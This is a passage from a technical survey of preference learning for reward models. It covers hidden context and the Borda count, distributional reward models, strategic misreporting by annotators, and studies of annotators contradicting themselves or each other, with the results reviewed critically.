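Essay advice wins 80% of the labels, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward ln 4, or about 1.4, higher than grant information. A system that maximises this reward always gives essay advice and produces an average utility of 1, half of what was possible. Raising the grant's value to low-income students from 10 to 1,000 wouldn't change any labels. If users had rated each response on a common numerical scale, an ordinary regression on the ratings would have recovered each response's average utility.

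The Borda count sometimes agrees with average utility. Theorem 3.2 gives a sufficient condition on how far a response's utility in each context departs from its average. These departures must be independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and they must be able to differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Annotators who misjudge every response by a random amount of the same typical size would meet this condition. The college example doesn't meet it, because everyone values essay advice equally while the value of grant information varies widely.

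The disagreement can arise even when every majority prefers the response with the higher average utility, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show with a constructed case. As in Xing's example, a response can lose narrowly to the best one and still rank first because it beats a third response by a wide margin.

Theorem 3.4 shows more generally that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited labels. The proof uses only two responses. Response A is worth 0 to everybody. In one world, B is worth 3 to half the population and −1 to the other half, for an average of 1. In a second world, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, for an average of −1. The labels split evenly in both worlds, so any method must give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one.

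The college example has the same ambiguity. If the grant information were worth 4 to low-income students instead of 10, its average utility would be 0.8 and essay advice would be the better choice, but the labels would still split 80 to 20.

### Questions that reveal more than one comparison

Asking someone to make the same comparison more than once can reveal how strong their preference is. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known amount of randomness, so someone who picks A nine times out of ten has a stronger preference than someone who picks it six times. The number of repeats needed to rank options by average utility grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two averages. For one of their methods, the average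 number of repeats needed doesn't grow as Δ shrinks.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.4, where an annotator asked again would always give the same label, whether the preference was mild or strong. Repeated labels are also scarce in practice. Aiyer and Shao point out that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

Showing annotators the same pair twice can at least help explain a split vote. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split can arise in three ways: everyone chooses inconsistently, two camps hold firm opposite views, or everyone would have called it a tie if allowed. Anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. On a repeated pair, annotators in firm camps give the same answer again, whereas the others contradict themselves half the time. A "no preference" button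 identifies the ties. The distinction matters because developers might average out inconsistent choices but give two firm camps different answers.

### The 2023 experiment

To test whether hidden context affects real reward models, Siththaranjan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, and both together. They used the resulting models to score test pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, and measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which response to an ordinary request was more helpful.

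| Training labels | Preferred the unsafe response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness alone was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Adding the helpfulness labels corrected most of this weakness, but the model trained on both sets of labels preferred the unsafe response in a quarter of the test pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the Borda count, under which an unsafe response can win enough comparisons on helpfulness to make up for those it loses on harmlessness.

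The experiment made the conflict sharper than it was in the original data. Most prompts in the harmlessness part of HH were attempts to get harmful behaviour, and most in the helpfulness part were innocent requests. The first reward models could therefore infer the objective from the prompt, so the context wasn't really hidden. To hide it, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 judged by the original objective instead, it agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time, so the new labels probably added errors of their own. The experiment also measured the preferences of reward models from 2023, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot with those models.

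### Predicting a spread of rewards

Distributional preference learning, the method that gives the paper its title, estimates a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which describe a bell curve. It predicts a label by

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

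where Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a value. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, A should win 92% of the labels. If both are 2, A should win 64%. A second version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced rewards, so the distribution can have two peaks.

More data won't necessarily make the spread disappear, because it is meant to represent hidden context rather than a shortage of labels. To measure how much hidden context a dataset contains, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapted a statistic from regression:

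$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average variance within responses}}.$$

An r² near 1 means that the prompt and response account for nearly all the variation in reward. In the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the combination. The method therefore detected the conflict without information about the two objectives. The categorical version gave lower values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, respectively. A score of 0.53 came from the combined labels in one version and from the harmlessness labels alone in the other, so a developer with only one dataset and one score would find it hard to interpret.

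The spread can also make the system more cautious. Suppose an unsafe response has a mean reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, because the two objectives disagree about it, while a safe one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The unsafe response has the higher mean, but its 1% quantile, the level that only 1% of its possible rewards fall below, is about −2.7, compared with −0.2 for the safe response. Scoring by this quantile instead of the mean therefore selects the safe response.

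| Model trained on the combined labels | Preferred the unsafe response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, scored by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Estimating the spread didn't help by itself, since both versions did worse than the ordinary model when scored by their means. The improvement came from scoring by the low quantile, which lowered helpfulness accuracy by about two points compared with the ordinary model.

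A low quantile suits this conflict because a refusal is rarely terrible by either objective, but it may not protect the minority in the college example. There, the worst result of grant information is 0 and the worst result of essay advice is 1, so a cautious system still gives essay advice. Subtracting 10 from both of the low-income students' utilities changes no labels, because they still prefer grant information by the same amount. But it lowers the worst result of essay advice to −9, so the cautious system switches to grant information. The choice depends on whether missing the information counts as a loss or only as a smaller gain, and comparisons can't show which.

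### Anchors for the mean and the variance

Comparisons also leave the means and standard deviations uncertain. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that adding a constant to every mean in a bell-curve model, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves all the model's predictions the same. Neither change affects which response has the highest mean or the highest low quantile, so a system could often ignore them.

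A more serious ambiguity arises when a prompt has only two responses, as in HH. Suppose response A's mean is 1 higher than response B's. The model predicts that A wins 58% of the labels whether the standard deviations are 4 for A and 3 for B or the reverse. But scoring by the 1% quantile picks B in the first case and A in the second. The labels for this pair can't show which response people disagree about more, so the model has to infer it from patterns in other prompts.

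Fang and colleagues solve this with anchors, which are judgements of a single response against a fixed standard. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, one for whether it passes a low threshold and one for whether it passes a high threshold. If the bell-curve assumption holds, the percentages of judgements above each threshold determine the response's mean and standard deviation. For example, with thresholds of 0 and 1, if 84% of judgements put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If 69% put it above 0 and 50% above 1, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

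The tests used four datasets, including MultiPref, in which annotators often disagreed. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, a Bradley-Terry model based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on MultiPref scored 71.7%. A bell-curve model without anchors scored 73.2%, and three versions with anchors scored between 78.4% and 82.1%. On a second test, PPE-P, the Bradley-Terry model scored 59.3%, higher than the model without anchors (57.7%) and one of the anchored versions (58.2%). Choosing responses by a low quantile also improved the results, according to a separate reward model's scores.

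It is unclear how much of the gain came from identifying the variance. The anchor labels came from another reward model or from a DeepSeek language model acting as a judge, so the anchored models learned from outside information about quality that the baselines never received. A Bradley-Terry model trained with the same information would have been a fairer comparison. The theory also assumes that an anchor label is a draw from people's varied judgements, but in the experiments a single score from the outside model determined both labels for each response. The anchors therefore contained no disagreement between people, and the variance they helped to estimate may partly reflect how hard the judge's scores were to predict.

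### Reasons to misreport

The Borda count adds up wins against every alternative, so people can sometimes get a better result by lying about pairs they care less about. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* describes five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, green second and blue third, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red gets 7 wins, blue 6 and green 2, so a reward model would favour red.

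If two of the blue supporters falsely claim to prefer green to red, red drops to 5 wins, green rises to 4, and blue comes first with 6. The lie works because a label about red and green also affects how red compares with blue. Paid annotators may have little reason to lie, but the college chatbot's customers might, because they will use the system that their labels shape.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that even methods designed for annotators with different preferences have this weakness. With one of these methods, a single strategic annotator could make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cared about. A method that never rewards lying would prevent this, but with k annotators, any such method can, in the worst case, achieve no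 more than 1/k of the best possible average utility. The proof uses a classic voting result that such a method must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved a more favourable result about ordinary pooled training in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Nobody gains by lying if annotators make no errors, the system faces the same mix of comparisons in use as in training, and everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same known features. The system must also pick between two options at random, with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, instead of always giving the one with the higher reward. Then the more a false label about red and green distorts that comparison, the more the liar loses, with no compensating gain for blue. If developers train the system to give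 only the highest-scoring response, as in the colour example, annotators can gain by lying.

### A compromise that nobody chose

The best argument for the Borda count is that it favours responses most people find acceptable. In the colour example, nobody ranks red last, while two of the five rank blue last. The rule also limits the influence of extreme preferences, since a person who cares a thousand times more than everyone else still contributes only a percentile. That hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Developers who have only comparisons can't switch to average utility, because Theorem 3.4 rules out recovering it in general.

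Some evidence also suggests that the college example is unusual. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual preferences from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and moral dilemmas. They compared the best possible average utility with what the system would achieve by answering each question as a randomly chosen participant would. The loss was limited in all four cases, because few people strongly preferred an option that the majority mildly opposed. But they inferred the strength of preferences from these choices, so their estimates would miss any need that the choices didn't reflect.

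Still, the Borda count isn't a reliable way to find compromises. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which one option comes second on every question and has the highest total utility, but the Borda count selects an option that comes first on two questions and last on the third. Critics of the rule also complain that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that the rule can pass over an option that beats every other in a majority vote, as blue does in the colour example.

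The stronger objection is that minor technical decisions can change the winner. If the developers had never included green, which nobody ranks first, blue would have beaten red by three votes to two. In language-model training, the alternatives are the responses the model happened to produce, and several near-copies of one answer can shift the rewards of the others. A proposed correction gives less weight to responses that are similar to many others, but developers must then decide what counts as similar.

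Data cleaning can have the same effect. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many developers replace the annotators' split votes with a single majority label before training. The reward model then ranks responses by how many majority votes they win, which is a different voting rule called Copeland's. In the colour example, this changes the winner from red to blue. A developer could think this step removes noise and not realise it had changed the system's goal.

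Real reward models may not follow the Borda count exactly either. Under the Borda count, a response that everyone prefers to another always scores higher. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof that the preferred response can fail to score higher when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, because the same weights also have to fit all the other comparisons.

The Borda count can be a sensible choice if developers choose it knowingly and have checked who supplies the labels. Usually a group's weight depends on how many of its members were recruited. High-income users have 80% of the influence on the college chatbot because they are 80% of its customers. Developers wrote separate instructions for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they can record which set each annotator followed, train two reward models and decide openly how to combine them. They can't do this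 when annotators interpret the same instructions differently and nobody records how.

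## Annotators who contradict their own ratings

Hidden context can also change within one person. An annotator may give the same response a high rating one day and a low rating the next. Differences between people can't explain this, so the learner needs a way to determine which rating, if either, shows what the annotator wants.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some ratings don't reflect any preference. The usual corrections for wrong labels, such as those for random flips, assume the annotator has a true preference that differs from the label, so they have nothing to recover if the annotator never had one.

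### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds, mostly using ideas from survey research and psychology.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The term comes from public opinion research. In 1964, Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times often correlated only weakly, as if many had answered at random. Krosnick later argued that people without an opinion answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey changes the pattern of answers a lot.

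A constructed preference is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed in 1971 that people may choose one gamble over another and still set a higher price on the one they rejected. People also choose differently when they read "90% survival rate" rather than "10% mortality rate", although the two phrases mean the same thing. Tversky and Kahneman analysed such framing effects in a 1981 paper. In Zaller's account of political opinion, people hold many considerations and sample a few each time someone asks, so their answers have reasons behind them but can change with the sample.

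A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task or in how the annotator did it, such as misreading a response or misunderstanding the scale. A genuine preference lasts over time, survives rewording, fits the person's related views and predicts what they do. Ghafouri and colleagues add that some genuine preferences are still unsettled, and they treat the four kinds as regions of a spectrum without sharp boundaries.

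### The same response, rated twice

The researchers looked for contradictions in two public datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. The participants rated the responses with a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains ratings from 100 people who scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

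Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. They found 136 inconsistent pairs among 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

Both figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, and the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other in some of the similar pairs. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies", the annotator rated that prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected, so these ratings were correct by the researchers' own standard.

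A stricter test used only the 44 PRISM pairs in which the same person rated the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. The two ratings in each pair differed by 15 to 90 points.

| Classification | Cases | Share | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | 33.1 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 9% | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | 22.0 |

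One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers couldn't think of a preference that would produce those scores, so they called this a non-attitude. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, so they called this a constructed preference. One annotator gave 47 and then 1 to a response that merely repeated the user's question, probably because they hadn't read it properly the first time.

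The 57% is a share of contradictions, so it can't be used to estimate how many ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. The researchers selected the 44 cases because the ratings differed, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't estimate how common each kind is overall.

The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues used generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as one of the features to identify a non-attitude, so a strong association between the two was almost guaranteed. They classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 cases about opinions, values or creative tasks, and they present this as support for their categories.

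Some of the apparent non-attitudes may be artifacts of the slider. Kirk and colleagues report that PRISM ratings cluster at 1, 50 and 100, and that a 50 can mean the person never moved the slider. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print, including the greeting, contain a score of exactly 50. Some of the ratings may also come from the same occasion. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed people two responses from the same model, and a model can easily produce identical replies to a short message like "thank you". Someone who saw the same text twice on one screen might have rated only one copy carefully.

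A change in rating also matters less for a reward model that learns from comparisons. If an annotator in a generous mood scores everything 20 points higher, the preference labels stay the same, because a label flips only when the two responses swap order. The paper's advice on choosing a threshold mentions this, but its 15-point rule doesn't account for it.

### The same request in different words

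Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms to test the effect of framing. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the observations across these three pairs, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring its alarms, but 0 to a request for ways to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

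| Equivalent pair | Average rating of each version | Gaps over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The Goldman Sachs question lowers the overall figure because almost everyone found both versions harmless. Without it, the share of large gaps is 23%.

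These are framing effects only if the prompts really are equivalent. Annotators as a group rated the first reactor prompt 15 points higher. They may have reacted to alarming words, or thought that someone who ignores alarms is more dangerous than someone who wants more power. The app prompts are a better example because their averages are almost equal, so the large gaps must have gone in both directions. But no annotator rated the same wording twice, so nobody knows how much the scores would have changed without rewording.

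In the other four pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was clearly worse, but annotators rated the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of observations. One person rated a description of children tormenting a cat 100 and a more graphic version 6. A reversed scale would explain those two ratings as well as a non-attitude would.

The researchers also surveyed 15 people. Rewording shifted the average rating by 17.7 points across two pairs, though the shift was statistically significant for only one. Two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by at least 15 points. These results are hard to reconcile, because such a large average shift would normally require more than two people to change a rating by that much.

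### Whether the errors lean one way

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. Removing the inconsistent annotators therefore changed the average rating, which would have stayed about the same if they had only added random noise. They also report that removing these annotators flipped the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They interpret this to mean that unstable judgements make a system more permissive than people want.

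However, "inconsistent" has a different meaning in this analysis. For each annotator, the researchers took all the prompts on one theme, such as child safety, and measured the variance of the ratings. They divided this by the variance they would expect from a random selection of the same person's ratings:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random selection}}.$$

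They interpret a ratio far below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones.

But Li and colleagues designed the prompts within a theme to differ in harmfulness. A language model wrote 11 versions of each original request, from innocent to clearly harmful, and the final set includes at most two versions of any request. Suppose two annotators rate five prompts on each of two themes. The first follows the intended levels and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 within each theme. The second gives everything in one theme at least 90 and everything in the other at most 10. The first annotator's ratio is about 1 and the second's is close to 0, so by this measure the first annotator is less reliable, despite having distinguished mild requests from dangerous ones.

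A ceiling effect could also produce the link with harm ratings. Someone who gives 100 to every prompt on a serious theme has a high average and no variance within that theme. Dividing by their overall variance doesn't correct for this if they use lower scores elsewhere. People who give a whole theme 0 would weaken the link, so this explanation requires more ratings at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

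The 18.6% is uncertain too. In a simulation in the paper's appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Using only the consistent half of annotators changed the label of 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half changed 11. Seventeen out of 150 is 11.3%, but the two counts together make 28, or 18.7%, so the reported figure may combine both comparisons. Dropping a random half of the annotators would also flip some close votes, but the simulation does not include that comparison.

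Ghafouri and colleagues also reply to the objection that the annotators were careless. PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and those who remained gave sensible ratings to clear-cut prompts. This makes general carelessness unlikely, but a person can pass every check and still misread one technical prompt out of 150.

### Repeated questions in other studies

A study of kidney allocation provides better evidence because it repeated questions deliberately. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three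 to five sessions over up to two weeks.

Participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They changed it least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. The Bradley-Terry model also predicts more reversals for closer choices. A 6% chance of picking the less favoured patient corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.8, and a 20% chance to a gap of about 1.4. Much of this instability is therefore compatible with a steady preference and the standard model of error.

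Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and found that the models agreed slightly less as more time passed. For the least stable participants, a model trained on one session usually got worse at predicting later answers. Other participants relied on fewer features as the study went on. They may have been tired, in which case a learner should prefer their early answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should prefer the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that one can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

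People seem less stable when they judge chatbot responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called a response only "slightly better", they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons. The experimenters then tested reward models only on the pairs where someone had called a response "much better".

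How consistently people rate depends on the question as well as the person. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated them again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same score in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity, and the average change was a third of a point or less. People may be more consistent when describing two texts than when deciding which one is better.

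Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if someone reversed their choice. Fifty people picked the better of two responses and then explained why. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as though they had chosen it. They didn't notice the swap in 91% of these trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This suggests that asking annotators for reasons, as Keswani and colleagues recommend, may produce reasons they made up afterwards. The result doesn't show that the original choices were wrong. The page showed only one response, so participants may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked.

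### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers repeat 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, then exclude unreliable annotators or give their labels less weight. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 job. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to rank ordinary annotators. Someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time could easily match their earlier answers on anywhere from 12 to 19 of 20 repeated items.

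The researchers didn't test whether filtering improves a reward model, and they call this an open question. Their analysis gives a reason to doubt that removing people is the best approach. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency. Differences between annotators accounted for only about 11% of the remaining variation in the ratio, while differences between themes accounted for about half. Some of the variation between themes probably reflects how widely the prompts in each theme ranged in harmfulness, but the result still suggests examining the questions before attributing inconsistency to the annotators.

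Filtering could also change the goal. In the kidney study, people who weighed more features gave less stable answers, and so did people who took longer over the repeated comparisons. A strict filter would therefore favour people who decide quickly by a simple rule. In PluriHarms, the same kind of filter would favour people who see more harm. Even if a developer wanted a stricter system, it would be better to choose one deliberately than to get one by removing "noise".

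Wu's experiments with reward models show why developers might not notice the damage from unstable labels. He reversed a random share of the labels in the HH dataset and measured the average gap between the scores the models gave to the better and worse responses. The gap halved when he reversed 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Yet reversing 10% lowered the small model's accuracy at picking the better response by less than one percentage point.

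Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did far more harm than reversing those on the 30% with the widest gaps. This is worrying because people's ratings are also least stable on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the close group, whereas an annotator with no preference would reverse only about half of them.

### What each answer should rule out

The four kinds of answer call for different treatment in the version space.

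| Kind of answer | What the learner should do with it |
|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Rule out nothing |
| Constructed preference | Keep the goals that fit each way of looking at the response |
| Measurement artifact | Discard the answer or ask again |
| Genuine preference | Rule out the goals that conflict with it |

Treating non-attitudes as preferences does the most damage to a learner with no error allowance. If an annotator tosses a coin for ten unrelated pairs, any goal that ranks all ten has a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing with every label, so the learner would almost certainly discard the right goal. If 40% of labels are coin tosses, spread evenly over all kinds of comparison, about 20% contradict the right goal. Angluin and Laird's learner, which allows for errors, can tolerate that if it has enough labels.

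If the non-attitudes are all about greetings, the learner can still work out the rest of the goal, but its inductive bias, rather than the labels, determines how it treats greetings. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were reversed, which left them with no information. The model trained on those reversed labels learned to score by length, although no annotator had asked for that.

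Constructed preferences are a form of hidden context, where the missing information is what the annotator had in mind. The two ratings of the answer about Kanye West fit two different goals, one that values neutrality and one that values a direct answer. If a learner allows only a single score, no goal fits both ratings, and averaging them to about 70 gives a goal that matches neither judgement. The learner would do better to keep both goals and query the annotator about which consideration should count.

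When an annotator's genuine preference is unsettled, a learner needs to tolerate errors up to a certain size, as in Hirsh's method. The only example among the 44 cases is an annotator who gave both 63 and 85 to a response that agreed with a political statement. A learner could keep every goal that scores the response between those numbers and still rule out the goals that score it as bad.

Repeat tests can't detect an annotator who answers a different question from the one the developers meant. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" gives the same answers each time, so the problem appears only when the learner compares their labels with those of people who read the word differently.

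## Annotators who disagree with each other

Annotators can contradict one another even when nobody has made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how often annotators disagree about chatbot responses, what they disagree about, and whether trained models can detect the disagreement.

### How often annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual annotators' labels for two datasets that had been released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs of responses and marked one response as slightly or significantly better, or called a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap in scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

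They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so reward models trained on that release were not trained on those pairs.

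Ordinary mistakes could produce much of this disagreement. If four annotators agree on which response is better, but each independently picks the wrong one 10% of the time, their votes will be split on 34% of pairs. Mistakes are a less likely explanation when two annotators hold strong and opposite preferences.

Annotators sometimes disagree about whether one answer is better than the other. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. The experimenters had already dropped a sixth annotator for agreeing less with the others, which makes the remaining agreement look better.

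### What they disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request that allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
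| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Response says the task is beyond the model | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift and got two answers, one of 356 words and one of 53. Another told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's qualities and the other imitated its command line, both reasonable readings of the request.

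To test the categories, three of the researchers who had helped to design them independently classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, counting only identical sets of causes as agreement.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. Their classification only partly supports this. Most pairs of responses differ in length or format, so a researcher can usually find a difference that might explain a split vote, even if the vote split because one annotator misread something. The taxonomy also has no category for careless annotators. Its "errors" category covers faults in the responses, which some annotators may have missed and others may have thought unimportant.

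### Whether models notice

A reward model could sensibly give the two responses in a contested pair similar scores. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, predicted an average gap of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. When annotators had strong and opposite preferences, the gap was 1.34, which is closer to the gap for agreed winners than to the gap for ties.

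They also measured whether a model could identify the strongly contested pairs. They used AUROC, which is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen clear one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Reward model | Detecting contested pairs (MultiPref, HelpSteer2) | Predicting annotators' choices (MultiPref, HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.46, 0.48 | 66%, 68% |
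| Bradley-Terry, every label | 0.44, 0.49 | 65%, 68% |
| Bell curve, earlier method | 0.55, 0.57 | 53%, 57% |
| Bell curve, new method | 0.62, 0.58 | 66%, 68% |
| Classifier for the 1-to-5 scores | not tested, 0.65 | not tested, 66% |

The ordinary models did no better than guessing at detecting contested pairs, even when they trained on every annotator's label. The earlier bell-curve method, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed for hidden context, detected some of them but was much worse at predicting choices. The new version also learned from ties and from the difference between slight and significant preferences, which removed that loss of accuracy. Even the best detector would rate a clear pair as more contested than a contested one about a third of the time.

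Automated judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of people, often to rank other models, had the same weakness. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner for 73% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 76% of those on which they strongly disagreed. When one response complied with a contested request and the other refused, it chose the compliant one 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When a request was ambiguous, a judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings, but 6.9 to those that asked the user what they meant. Such judges would mark down a chatbot whose developer had reasonably chosen to make it cautious and have it ask questions. All these models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

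### Three explanations for a 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a short answer to a long one. The table gives three situations that would produce this split.

| Situation | Two people give different answers | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | People who would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards the short answer and picks it 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
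| 60% always want the short answer and 40% always want the long one | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always want the short answer and 80% don't care, so they pick at random | 48% | 40% | 80% |

A system that always gives the short answer suits everyone in the first situation and bothers nobody in the third. In the second, it always gives 40% of users the answer they don't want, and it would do better to ask users which they prefer or remember their preferences.

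The pooled labels are the same in all three situations. The Bradley-Terry model gives the short answer an advantage of ln 1.5, or about 0.4, in each of them, and more labels only make that estimate more precise. Saravanan and colleagues showed that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish such situations. For any two that produce the same split, any test for telling them apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

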